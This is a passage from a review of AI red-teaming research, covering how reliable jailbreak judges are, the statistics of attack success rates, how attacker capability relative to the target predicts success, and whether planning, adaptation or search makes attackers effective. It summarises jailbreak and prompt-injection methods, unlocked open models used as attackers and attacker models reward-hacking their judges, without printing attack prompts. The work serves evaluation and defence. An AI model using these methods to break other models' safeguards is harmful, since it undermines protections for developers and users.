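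*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of judges, testing six on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of the first set and 95% of the second, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second on both sets. HarmBench's judge also did well, with 88% agreement on the first set. JADES had some advantage on the first set, because the same paper had introduced both, but it also did best on the second.

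A weak judge can reach high agreement when few of the replies are real successes. Mu's second set leaves out refusals, and only 73 of its 330 replies are real successes, so a judge that rejected every reply would be right 78% of the time. A judge using JailbreakBench's instructions reached 85.5% agreement on this set, but more than a third of the replies it flagged were not successes. A low false-positive rate doesn't make a judge reliable either. *MultiBreak* (2026), a set of jailbreaks that run over several turns, reports that its GPT judge rarely flagged harmless replies but agreed poorly with people. Another judge, Llama Guard, flagged many harmless replies.

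Repeated attempts make false positives much more serious. If a target is never jailbroken but the judge has a false-positive rate of 4% per attempt, about the best that Mu found, the chance of at least one false success in 25 attempts is 1 − 0.96^25. The measured ASR@25 is then about 64%. Nguyen and colleagues similarly calculate that an error rate of 1% over 50 attempts produces a measured rate of about 39.5%.

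These calculations assume that errors are independent and equally likely on every goal. If they occur mainly on a few goals, the false reading is lower. Plain refusals are easier to judge than the replies in Mu's second set, so a target that refuses outright should produce fewer errors. Still, an error rate that seems acceptable for single replies can account for most of the reported successes when only one reply in 25 has to pass. Researchers who report ASR@k therefore need to check the judge on the whole procedure, including the step that selects the best reply.

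### Attackers that exploit the judge

An attack can also favour replies that fool the judge. In the preliminary runs of *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz and colleagues let each attacker decide whether it had succeeded, which led to many false positives. After reading the conversations, they attributed these to reward hacking, scoring well on the measure without doing the task.

GPT-4o then served as an outside judge. It returned a verdict and a reason, which the attacker used to plan its next attempt. An attacker could adapt to that judge as well, so o3 rechecked the apparent successes under different instructions. No attacker saw those instructions or the results. The published success rates count only the successes that o3 confirmed.

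Using o3 as a hidden second judge was a sensible precaution, but it reviewed only the conversations that GPT-4o had judged successful. It could therefore remove false successes but not recover real ones that GPT-4o had missed. It also wasn't fully independent, because o3 was one of the attackers. When the team tested whether models could jailbreak copies of themselves, o3 served as attacker, target and judge.

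An attack that produces enough replies can benefit from a judge's errors even without feedback from the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, retries a request with small random changes, here up to 10,000 times. In one comparison it had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but it dropped to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. For the attacks that search step by step for a better prompt, people didn't rate later replies as consistently more harmful than earlier ones.

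The best-known finding of *A Coin Flip for Safety* is that four common judges did little better than a coin flip. HarmBench's judge, for example, was right on only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests. The study used a very different sample from Mu's, which is probably why the two seem to contradict each other. People labelled only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out nearly all the easy refusals and kept the replies that had fooled that judge. The result is therefore weak evidence about accuracy on ordinary replies, but it is a serious reason to doubt judges on flagged replies, which are the ones counted in a success rate.

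It also casts some doubt on the ranking reversal that Feng and colleagues found after 15 attempts. The random changes to letters and capitals in their study are the same kind of attack as Best-of-N, and successes were counted with HarmBench's judge. Their method treats attacker, target and judge as one system, so it predicts the judge's false positives along with the real successes. With a second judge, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 89% instead of 93%, which is somewhat reassuring, but two judges can make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a panel of judges can't replace human labels. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is really harmful.

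### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, a small set of goals gives an imprecise result. For n goals and a measured rate p, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 goals and a measured success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±14 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. The margin falls to ±7 points with 200 goals and ±5 with 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many goals.

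The margin of error is wider for the difference between two attackers' success rates than for either rate alone. In the PAIR experiment described earlier, which used 100 requests per attacker, Mixtral's lead over GPT-3.5 is 19 points, give or take 11, and its lead over Vicuna is 10 points, give or take 10, if each attacker's results are treated as a separate sample. The first lead is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the second might be. All three attackers faced the same requests, so comparing them request by request could be more precise, but that requires the individual results, not just the totals.

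Extra attempts don't make up for too few goals, because they show more exactly how the target behaves on those goals but not how it would behave on others. Similar goals add less information than distinct ones. Nguyen and colleagues took their 50 requests from a selection meant to remove near-duplicates, yet three of the requests are for help breaking into government databases. They also ran the full experiment only once, so they can't say how much a second run would differ, and they don't claim statistical significance.

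The simple formula fails near 0% and 100%. If an attack succeeds on none of 50 goals, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as though the target were certainly safe. The Wilson interval, which Timm and colleagues use, avoids this and gives a range from 0% to about 7%. On two models, none of their 1,000 random jailbreaks was universal, so the upper limit on the universal share is about 0.4%. That limit applies only to jailbreaks assembled in the same way from the same parts.

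Checks on judges have sampling error too. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the researchers agreed with their judge on 91% of 80 replies they had picked for being hard to classify. With so few replies, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%, a difference that would matter a great deal over 25 attempts.

### What a report must state

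Readers can interpret an attack success rate only if they know the goals, the attempts allowed, the attacker's access to the target, the target's settings, the judge and how the results were aggregated. Nguyen and colleagues list these six and many other details, such as failed calls and the code that extracts the judge's scores. The table applies the six to one of their results, for PAIR against Vicuna-7B.

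| Item | What to state | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Their source, number and selection | 50 AdvBench requests, with near-duplicates removed |
| Attempts | The maximum number of replies and the rule for stopping | Three searches of up to three rounds each, ending early on success |
| Access | What the attacker can see or change | Prompts and replies only |
| Target settings | Model version, standing instructions, temperature and any filters | Vicuna-7B at temperature 0.8 |
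| Judge | Model, instructions, threshold, error rates and any role in the attack | Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions and a threshold of 0.5; it also guided the attack, and its error rates are unknown |
| Aggregation | How the separate verdicts become one number | A request counts if the best of three final replies passes |

The attack success rate was 34%, with a Wilson interval of about 22% to 48%. Scoring by keyword matching would have given 96%. The rate also needs a baseline with the same number of tries. The plain requests, sent once each, scored 24% on this target, while PAIR could draw up to nine replies per request. Without a score for sending each plain request nine times, we can't tell how much of the 34% came from the attacker's prompts.

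## General capability and the gap between attacker and target

To measure how much the attacking model contributes to a jailbreak's success, researchers have to change the attacker while keeping the goals, the number of attempts, the method and the judge the same. They can't separate the attacker's contribution from these other factors using a single success rate, such as PAIR's 34% against Vicuna-7B. Panfilov and colleagues compared 22 attackers this way and also varied the targets. They conclude that more capable models are better attackers, and that success falls sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. Later evidence mostly supports the finding about attackers, but the finding about targets is less certain because a more capable target may also have had better safety training.

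### Over 600 pairs of models

The study first appeared in May 2025 as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*. The February 2026 revision, published by the machine-learning conference ICLR, replaces "Laws" with "Trends" in the title. The more modest word suits the evidence better, since some targets don't fit the pattern.

The attackers were the 22 unlocked open models described earlier, so differences between them should mostly reflect ability rather than refusals. With 29 targets there were 638 possible pairs, and the results cover more than 600 of them. The attackers used PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo. The goals were the first 50 requests in HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts at each, so the main measure is ASR@25.

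Panfilov and colleagues measured general capability by a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects. The score is only a proxy for skill at attacking, since none of the questions involves getting another model to do something. But a model with a high score is usually also good at other things, such as following long instructions and reasoning about a reply, and these skills could help an attacker more than academic knowledge does.

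With 50 goals, the success rate of any one attacker-target pair has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. Averaging an attacker's results over many targets removes much of the random variation, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of goals, because every pair faced the same 50. These were the first 50 requests on a list rather than a random sample. The team found the same trend in a second dataset, which makes it less likely that the result depends on these particular requests.

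Judge errors matter less here than they would for a single success rate. If false positives raised weak and strong attackers' scores alike, they would hide a difference between attackers rather than create one. They could produce a false trend only if more capable attackers elicited more replies that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

### How success changes with capability

An attacker's average success rate across targets rises almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Panfilov and colleagues report the correlation as above 0.84 in one place and above 0.88 in another. If these are ordinary linear correlations, the MMLU-Pro score accounts for at least 71% of the variation in success rate between attackers by the lower figure and at least 77% by the higher one. Both are high for a test unrelated to jailbreaks, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

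Attack success falls as the target's capability score rises, and it falls steeply once the target's score exceeds the attacker's. The same attacker can therefore succeed often against one target and rarely against another. Readers can learn little about either model from a paper that reports only one attacker's success rate on one target, since a high rate could mean a strong attacker or a weak target.

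### A curve for the capability gap

To put both trends into one equation, Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap δ as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, a score of 62% about 0.49 and a score of 80% about 1.39. Gains near the top of the scale count for more, so going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, while going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41. A positive gap means the attacker is more capable than the target.

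The curve follows from one assumption, that each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of a successful attack by the same factor. Call that factor e^k, and let e^b be the odds of success when the two models are equally capable. Then

ASR / (1 − ASR) = e^b × e^(kδ)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

logit(ASR) = kδ + b

and solving for the success rate gives

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^−(kδ + b))

Here k is the slope, which measures how much the gap matters, and b sets the overall level. The curve levels off before reaching 0% or 100%, whereas a straight line would eventually predict success rates outside that range. Between about 20% and 80% the curve is nearly straight, so it agrees with the almost linear rise in the attackers' averages.

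Panfilov and colleagues fitted the curve to individual targets and report a median k of 1.73 and a median b of −0.79. At the median k, each additional unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6. If the attacker scores 62%, as Qwen-2.5-72B did after unlocking, and the target scores 40%, the gap is 0.49 + 0.41 = 0.90, so kδ + b is about 0.76 and the predicted success rate is 68%. The table gives this case and two others, and its last column shows what would happen if b were positive instead of negative.

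| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap δ | Predicted ASR@25, b = −0.79 | Predicted ASR@25, b = +0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 40% | 0.90 | 68% | 91% |
| 62% | 62% | 0 | 31% | 69% |
| 62% | 80% | −0.90 | 9% | 32% |

The last column is there because the paper is inconsistent about the sign of b. The equation has the same form in the appendix, but the intercepts given there for individual targets are mostly positive, apart from those for the early Llama models, which is hard to reconcile with a median of −0.79. The minus sign may be a mistake, or the two parts of the paper may define a quantity differently. A positive b would also fit the description of the trend better. With b at −0.79, success drops to 50% while the attacker is still ahead by 0.46, whereas with b at +0.79, it stays above 50% until the target is ahead by 0.46. The sign of b doesn't affect the slope of the curve, but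 it leaves the level uncertain, so predictions for a particular pair could be wrong by more than 30 points.

A less obvious limitation appears when the equation is written out for a single target:

logit(ASR) = k × logit(attacker's score) + [b − k × logit(target's score)]

For any one target, everything in the square brackets is constant, so a fit to that target's results shows how success changes with the attacker's capability but can't show whether the target's capability matters. If the target had a different MMLU-Pro score, the same data would give the same slope and a different b. The claim that more capable targets resist better depends on comparisons between targets, which also differ in who trained them, when, and how carefully.

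### The early Llama models

Meta's early Llama models resist attacks much better than their capability suggests. In the results given earlier, Vicuna-13B succeeded on 78% of requests when it attacked a copy of itself with PAIR, but on only 4% when it attacked Llama-2-7B with TAP. If capability alone explained that gap, a slope of 1.73 would put Llama-2-7B's MMLU-Pro score at about 83%, far above what a small model from 2023 could achieve. The two experiments used different requests and judges, but those differences can hardly explain so large a gap.

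The common explanation is that Meta's safety training was unusually thorough. If so, a developer can make a weak model hard to jailbreak, and a target's b partly measures its safety training.

The same explanation complicates the general trend. Developers have improved their safety training as they made their models more capable, so in a sample of models from different years, capable targets could resist better because of their capability, their safety training or both. To separate the two, researchers would need targets that differ in capability but have had the same safety training, and the early Llama models suggest that the results could look quite different.

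### Better attacks or better judging

In these experiments the attacker model also graded the target's replies during the attack, so capable attackers might do better because their grading guides the search better, rather than because they write better prompts. Panfilov and colleagues tested the judge's effect and found that a better judge was better at picking out the most successful prompt but didn't raise ASR@25.

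The two results are compatible because ASR@25 counts a success on any attempt, even if the judge inside the loop missed it. That judge can raise ASR@25 only by helping the attacker write better prompts on later attempts, and apparently it didn't. This suggests that capable attackers' advantage comes mostly from the prompts they write. A better judge would still help a tester who can submit only one prompt, or who has too many replies to read.

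### Evidence on attackers

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent support for the finding about attackers, although it studied prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In each of 100 invented scenarios, an assistant was working on a user's task, and the attacker could plant text in the output of one of the assistant's tools. The attacker tried to make the assistant take an unrelated and harmless action, such as recording a health measurement when the user had asked to book a tutor. The attackers were groups of agents that shared notes. The targets included several open models and four versions of Google's Gemini, with the protections outside the Gemini models switched off. Every target resisted less as the attacking models became more capable.

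The harmless goals make this a purer test of whether a model obeys the right instructions. They also give attackers less reason to refuse, which makes refusals less likely to have distorted the comparison. But resisting an injection and refusing a harmful request are different skills, so the result supports the general idea but does not confirm the curve.

Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek (2025) tried to repeat the finding with jailbreaks and found a weaker relation. In *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, they ran more than 6,000 conversations between attackers and targets of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, using tasks from JailbreakBench. Three language models judged how harmful the results were. Average harm correlated at 0.51 with the logarithm of the attacker's size divided by the target's. By that measure, relative size accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in average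 harm.

The difference has two likely causes. First, size is a cruder measure of capability than a benchmark score, because a recent small model can be more capable than an older large one. Second, attackers that refused more often tended to cause less harm (a correlation of −0.93), so refusals may have hidden part of the effect of capability. Nathanson and colleagues also found that harm scores varied more between attackers (variance 0.18) than between targets (0.10), so the choice of attacker mattered more in their sample.

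*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) contains a clear exception. Its attackers tried to get unfaithful answers from two Llama-3.1 models rather than jailbreak them. The table shows how often attackers from three model families succeeded.

| Attacker | Against Llama-3.1-8B | Against Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.9% | 4.3% |
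| Qwen2-72B | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.3% | 13.0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 7.5% | 6.7% |

The larger model was the better attacker in the Llama and Qwen families, which fits the trend. In Microsoft's Phi family, the smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, was better, and it outperformed every other model in the table by a margin too wide to be chance. The smallest Qwen also outperformed the largest Llama. Capability seems to predict attacker performance better within a family than between families, although three pairs of models are too few to be sure. The results also don't show why Phi-3.5-mini did so well, or whether it would do equally well at jailbreaks.

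These experiments don't prove that capability itself makes an attacker effective, because models with higher MMLU-Pro scores also tend to be newer and to follow instructions better. To establish the cause, researchers would have to improve one ability in one model and keep its other abilities unchanged. Special training can also make an attacker more effective than its general capability would predict. At the same number of queries to the target, the trained attacker in *GPT-Red* succeeded more often than GPT-5.5, a very capable general model.

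### Evidence on targets

Later results disagree on whether more capable models resist attacks better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives evidence that they do, from a public competition in which people tried to plant instructions for AI agents. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable Anthropic model tested, compared with 1.0% against the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against the small Haiku 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and more resistant than Nova 1 Premier. Across all the models, however, model family and training predicted resistance better than capability did.

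An earlier competition found even less of a relation between capability and robustness. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability benchmarks, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to attack. Kurakin and colleagues also found that three recent open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, had very little resistance to injection despite high scores on standard benchmarks.

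The relation can even be reversed. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), attacks succeeded more often on models that produced better travel plans, financial articles and computer code, as rated by a language model. This is possibly because an agent has to be competent to carry out a harmful task, so a weak model may fail without having resisted. HarmBench's judge largely avoids this effect because it counts faulty attempts as successes.

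*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* helps reconcile these results. It finds that without explicit safety training, larger models aren't consistently harder to attack. They do learn to resist from fewer examples of attacks, although the training takes more computing power. On this account, capability makes safety training more effective but doesn't replace it. That would explain why resistance rises with capability within Anthropic's family, where the models have probably had similar safety training, but not reliably elsewhere.

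The best recent test with jailbreaks points to the same conclusion. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. The attackers were open models from Alibaba's Qwen family with their refusals removed. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of five judges, all from different developers, rated it harmful. The attackers used both TAP and PAP against all three targets, with PAP limited to one persuasive attempt without feedback.

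| Target, oldest first | Attacker | TAP | TAP, counting only prompts that the target answered | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-32B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Fable 5 | Qwen3-32B | 5.0% | 9.7% | 0.4% |
| Fable 5.1 | Qwen3.8-27B | 8.8% | 12.1% | 7.6% |

Resistance improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then worsened in Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. As Franco points out, the comparison is flawed because the attacker changed before the last round, when the first one was no longer the strongest available. A better attacker could explain some of the decline, but hardly all of it. With a slope of 1.73, the attacker would have to improve by about 0.34 on the logit scale to account for the change in TAP's results and by 1.72 to account for PAP's. No single improvement fits both figures unless the slope differs greatly between the two methods. A change in how Anthropic trained the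 model to handle persuasion is a more natural explanation.

These results neither confirm nor refute the curve. If b is −0.79, TAP's 8.5% success rate against Opus 4.8 corresponds to a gap of −0.92, such as the gap between an attacker that scores 70% on MMLU-Pro and a target that scores 85%. If b is +0.79, the gap is −1.83, and with the same attacker the target would have to score 94%. Both gaps are plausible between an open model of moderate size and a leading closed one. The stricter judging in this test would also have lowered the success rates by an unknown amount.

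### Will human testers lose their effectiveness?

Panfilov and colleagues use the curve to forecast what happens to an attacker whose capability stays fixed while targets improve. Their main example is a human tester. The argument has four premises:

1. An attacker's success depends on the gap between its capability and the target's.
2. The capability of human testers is roughly fixed, at least compared with that of models.
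3. Targets will go on becoming more capable.
4. The curve holds for human attackers, and for larger gaps than those in the experiment.

If all four are true, human testers will eventually find almost nothing, even if the models remain vulnerable to stronger attackers. Suppose, for example, that a skilled tester is equivalent to an attacker with an MMLU-Pro score of 85%. With b at −0.79, the curve predicts the following success rates as targets improve.

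| Target's score | Predicted ASR@25 for the tester |
|---|---|
| 70% | 68% |
| 85% | 31% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 98% | 1% |

The easiest premise to accept is that targets will become more capable. It is much less certain that attack success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target, because this requires the target's own capability to affect how hard it is to attack. The competitions suggest that people find more capable models harder to attack within some families, but that a capable model with poor safety training is still an easy target. Human testers could therefore stay effective against badly trained models indefinitely.

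Human testers' ability to jailbreak models is also probably not fixed. Testers learn from one another, share successful prompts and can have a language model write prompts for them. A person who uses an unaligned attacker becomes more capable with each new model. The forecast therefore applies only to people who write prompts by hand, and it doesn't suggest that testers will stop being useful for choosing goals or checking results.

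MMLU-Pro is also a poor measure for this forecast. A person can be excellent at jailbreaking and bad at chemistry, so no exam score describes a tester's skill. The test also stops distinguishing between models as they approach a perfect score. In the table above, the step from 95% to 98% cuts the predicted success rate from 5% to 1%, but a few badly written questions could account for that three-point difference. Differences in how models present their answers have a similar effect. On the median slope, the four points that Qwen-2.5-32B gained from unlocking multiply its predicted odds of success by 1.3, while a rise from 90% to 94% would multiply them by 2.6. Researchers could switch to a harder test, but they would then have to refit the curve.

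The experiment couldn't check the predictions in the lower part of the table. With 50 goals, one success is already 2%, so a single pair can't confirm a prediction of 1%. The rates also assume 25 attempts, but a large group of people can make thousands. Even a 0.5% success rate per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts. A new kind of attack could also help all attackers at once, whatever their score. The four methods imitate what human testers did in 2023 and 2024, so it is reasonable to apply the results to ordinary manual testing, but not to tactics that people have yet to invent.

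Direct evidence about human testers is mixed. Kurakin and colleagues report that human attacks on the latest models were close to useless by the autumn of 2026. Fewer than 1% of the injections carried over from a public competition worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, while the automated attackers still succeeded. This seems consistent with the argument, but people had written those injections for other models, and the test replayed them without letting anyone adapt them. It therefore shows that old human attacks stop working, but it doesn't show that people can't find new ones.

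Timm and colleagues found that expertise still helped in mid-2026. They compared jailbreaks that experts built from a fixed set of components with random combinations of the same components. The experts' jailbreaks had a higher average success rate on every model, and their advantage tended to be largest on the models most vulnerable to random combinations. On the two most vulnerable, Grok and Gemini, the experts tended to succeed in the same areas of misuse as the random search, with a correlation of 0.93. Expertise thus made attacks on known weak points more effective but didn't reveal new ones. The study doesn't show how experts would compare with a strong language model as the attacker, or how well they would do if they could invent their own components.

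The forecast is reasonable for people who write short prompts by hand against well-defended models. The evidence doesn't support putting a date on it, or claiming more generally that human testing will soon be pointless.

### Do stronger open models endanger systems already in use?

The second argument reverses the situation. Here the target stays the same and the attackers improve:

1. The resistance of a deployed system stays about the same after its release.
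2. Against a given target, more capable attackers succeed more often.
3. Developers will go on releasing more capable open models.
4. People can remove the refusals from those models and use them as attackers.

A system that resisted every available attacker at its release may therefore become vulnerable later, even though the system itself has not changed. For example, if a target scores 70% and b is −0.79, the predicted success rate is 17% for an attacker that scores 60% and 54% for one that scores 80%. If b is +0.79, the rates are 51% and 85%. The sign of b affects how high the rates are, but the increase is large in both cases.

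This argument is better supported than the forecast about human testers, because Panfilov and colleagues observed the relation it depends on. They kept each target fixed and changed the attacker, so differences in safety training between targets can't explain a trend within a single target's results. Kurakin and colleagues later found a trend in the same direction with newer models and a different kind of attack.

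Deployed systems will also face better attackers if an attacker's success really depends on its ability to persuade or to follow instructions, rather than on general capability, as long as new open models improve at those skills along with their benchmark scores. This prediction would fail if scores rose without those skills, for instance if developers raised exam scores with training that did nothing for an attacker. Phi-3.5-mini shows that the opposite mismatch can occur too, and that a small model may be a more dangerous attacker than we would expect from its size.

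Saturation is a problem here too. Once several open models score around 90% on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark can't show which of them is the better attacker, and the curve needs exact scores to make a useful prediction. The highest-scoring attackers in the study were well below that level, so applying the curve to the open models of late 2026 is an extrapolation. Success might stop rising because a target refuses certain requests however well an attacker phrases them.

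The argument's most questionable premise is that a deployed system stays the same. The developer of a closed model can retrain it, add filters, ban accounts or withdraw it. Panfilov and colleagues measured attacks on models rather than on products with all their safeguards. Developers of open models can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. The argument therefore applies best to older open models that remain in use, and to products whose owners rarely update them.

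Weaker models may be at risk even from attackers that never interact with them. Damianakis and Psounis wrote jailbreaks with the help of one model and tried them on another. The source models were DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the targets were three open models with between 3 and 27 billion parameters. They suggest that jailbreaks transfer most easily when the source model is more capable than the target, or better trained to recognise harm. They conclude that wider access to advanced models puts weaker models without comparable safeguards at greater risk.

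Franco suggests how vulnerable the best-defended closed systems currently are. An unlocked 32-billion-parameter model running on local hardware got 1,315 confirmed harmful replies from Opus 4.8 using four kinds of attack, without a human expert's help. Only one attacker was tested against Opus 4.8, so the experiment can't show that a stronger attacker would get more harmful replies. Repeating the attacks on the same version of Opus with each better open model that is released would test this directly.

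## Planning and learning from failed attempts

More capable models usually make better attackers, but a benchmark score doesn't show why. They may be better at planning, which means choosing an approach before sending the target anything, or at adaptation, which means learning from failures and changing the approach in response to the target's replies. Both differ from search, which means making more attempts.

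In the onion soup example, an attacker plans if it decides in advance to work up to the recipe over several messages. It searches if it writes twenty prompts and sends them all. It adapts if it gets a page on the soup's history, notices that the quantities are missing and writes its next prompt to get them.

Most published attackers combine adaptation, planning and search. The evidence of benefit is strongest for adaptation. Planning also seems to help, but experiments usually also give the planner extra information or computation. Search nearly always helps, and it explains part of the success that researchers credit to more sophisticated methods.

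### How to tell them apart

Let h(k) be the share of goals that the attacker reaches on attempt k, out of those that survived the first k − 1 attempts. Then

ASR@k = 1 − [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(k)]

A good plan should raise h(1), the chance that the first attempt succeeds. More search only adds attempts, each of which multiplies the probability of overall failure by 1 − h(k), where h(k) is the chance that attempt k succeeds after all earlier ones have failed. If attempts on the same goal are independent, h(k) normally falls as k grows, because the easier goals tend to succeed early and leave the harder ones. For example, if attempts succeed with probability 0.2 on half the goals and never on the rest, h(k) falls from 10% on the first attempt to about 2.4% on the tenth. An attacker that learns from failure can reverse this decline, so a rising h(k) is a sign of adaptation.

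Many papers report only overall success rates. *AutoAdv* (2025) gives a success rate of 86% for five-turn attacks and 35% for one-turn attacks, and credits the difference to the attacker's use of feedback. But if all the goals were equally hard, five independent attempts that each had a 35% chance of success would reach 1 − 0.65^5, or 88%. Real goals differ in difficulty, so independent attempts would probably do worse, and adaptation may well have contributed, but the two rates alone aren't enough to establish whether it did.

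### Planning before the first message

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tested planning on customer-service agents, which have to follow a company's rules. Its system, CRAFT, tries to make an airline's agent break a rule, for instance by cancelling a ticket that doesn't qualify for cancellation. The attacker's task is similar to jailbreaking, though this isn't strictly a jailbreak because the rules concern business rather than safety.

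In CRAFT, one module reads the airline's policy and picks out the relevant rules, another plans the approach, a third lists what the customer should avoid mentioning, and a fourth holds the conversation. The researchers tested the effect of removing modules on 20 requests, running each request four times. GPT-4o ran the conversation module and was also the target.

| Version of the attacker | Success in one attempt | At least one success in four |
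|---|---|---|
| Full system | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Without the list of things to avoid | 67.5% | 85.0% |
| Without the policy reader | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Without the planner or the list | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Without the planner | 46.6% | 60.0% |
| Simulated customer with no plan or policy | 42.5% | 60.0% |

The full system succeeded more often with one attempt than the simulated customer did with four, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. Learning from earlier runs can't explain it either, because the attackers didn't adapt from one run to the next.

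The size of the effect is less certain. With 80 runs, the margin of error on the 70% is about ±10 points, and probably larger because the four runs of each request resemble one another. Removing the planner alone also appears to hurt performance more than removing both it and the list, which is probably due to chance or a mistake. 80 runs can't produce a rate of 46.6%, and the rates for two, three and four attempts without the planner are identical to those for the simulated customer.

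The design controls for the general capability of the model that talks to the target, but not for computation, because Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did the planning on top of GPT-4o's work. The gain is unlikely to come from Llama being more capable, since it was a slightly weaker attacker than GPT-4o when each held the conversation. A more serious problem is that CRAFT had the airline's policy and the simulated customer did not. Removing the policy reader lowered the score by 15 points even with the planner still in place. The experiment therefore shows the value of planning with knowledge of the target's rules, rather than the value of planning alone.

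An attacker also has to be able to carry out a plan. Nakash and colleagues kept Llama as the planner and tried five models to hold the conversation. Compared with the simulated customer, CRAFT raised the average success rate by nearly 20 percentage points when Llama held the conversation, but by only 5 when GPT-4o-mini did.

Planning seems to help with ordinary jailbreaks too. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) tested an attacker against GPT-5 while adding components in stages. The attacker succeeded 46% of the time with a planner, 56% after adding a controller that reviews progress, and 66% after also adding a store of strategies from earlier attacks. The researchers also varied the planning model and the message-writing model separately, and found that the planner's reasoning ability mattered most. This suggests that capability helps an attacker more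 in planning than in wording. However, the better planners were also more capable models, so the result doesn't separate planning from general capability.

In *ATTCK-R*, curating the attacker's tactics raised its success rate most, while returning to an earlier point after a setback mainly made attacks faster. The full system used more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than any other system compared. Planning follow-up messages and updating its estimates about the target took about 34,000 tokens, while GALA, an earlier method, used about 32,000 in total. A fair test of planning would let the simpler attacker use the same number of tokens on more attempts.

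### When more attempts look like better planning

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, come closer to such a test. They compared five attacks that work over several turns on the same 159 HarmBench requests. They first ran each attack as its inventors intended, with up to 50 messages to the target, then reran it with at most ten messages, three retries per turn and no fresh starts.

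The table shows the results for GPT-5. The first two success rates use each attack's own judge. The last uses the smaller allowance and counts a success only if three judges agree.

| Attack | Overall strategy | When it writes its prompts | Up to 50 messages | Up to 10 messages | Up to 10, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Fixed | During the conversation | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
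| X-Teaming | New for each run | During the conversation | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | Fixed | In advance | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | New for each run | In advance | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | Fixed | In advance | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |

X-Teaming prepares several plans and starts again with a new one after a failure. Under the smaller allowance, its score on GPT-5 fell by 25 points, while Crescendo, which doesn't prepare multiple plans, lost nothing. This reduced X-Teaming's lead from 32 points to 7. On the other three targets, Crescendo scored higher when all three judges had to agree. Much of X-Teaming's original advantage therefore came from the number of plans it could try. Its remaining lead on GPT-5 may be real, but with 159 requests, a 7-point difference could also be chance.

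Under the strictest count, the two most successful attacks write each prompt after reading the target's last reply. The other three write a sequence of prompts in advance and repair it when something goes wrong. This suggests that adaptation matters more than detailed planning, but the attacks also differ in other ways. To separate these differences, Zhang and colleagues replaced one part of Crescendo at a time. Replacing the part that writes the prompts lowered success substantially. Replacing the rules for repairing a prompt, and for deciding whether to retry or start again, had a more moderate effect.

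They then compared X-Teaming's separate plans with repeated runs of Crescendo's single strategy, with enough randomness that the runs differed. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming improved more slowly and ended at about the same level, so having many named strategies was no better in the end than running one good strategy many times.

The value of more attempts also depends on the target. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) used an evolutionary search that varies its prompts. With ten attempts per request, it succeeded on all 50 requests against Qwen3-8B and on 96% against Llama-3.1-70B, so doubling the number to 20 added almost nothing. More robust targets needed more attempts. Comparisons on weak targets can therefore make search look useless because success rates are already close to 100%.

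### A cycle of planning, attack and debriefing

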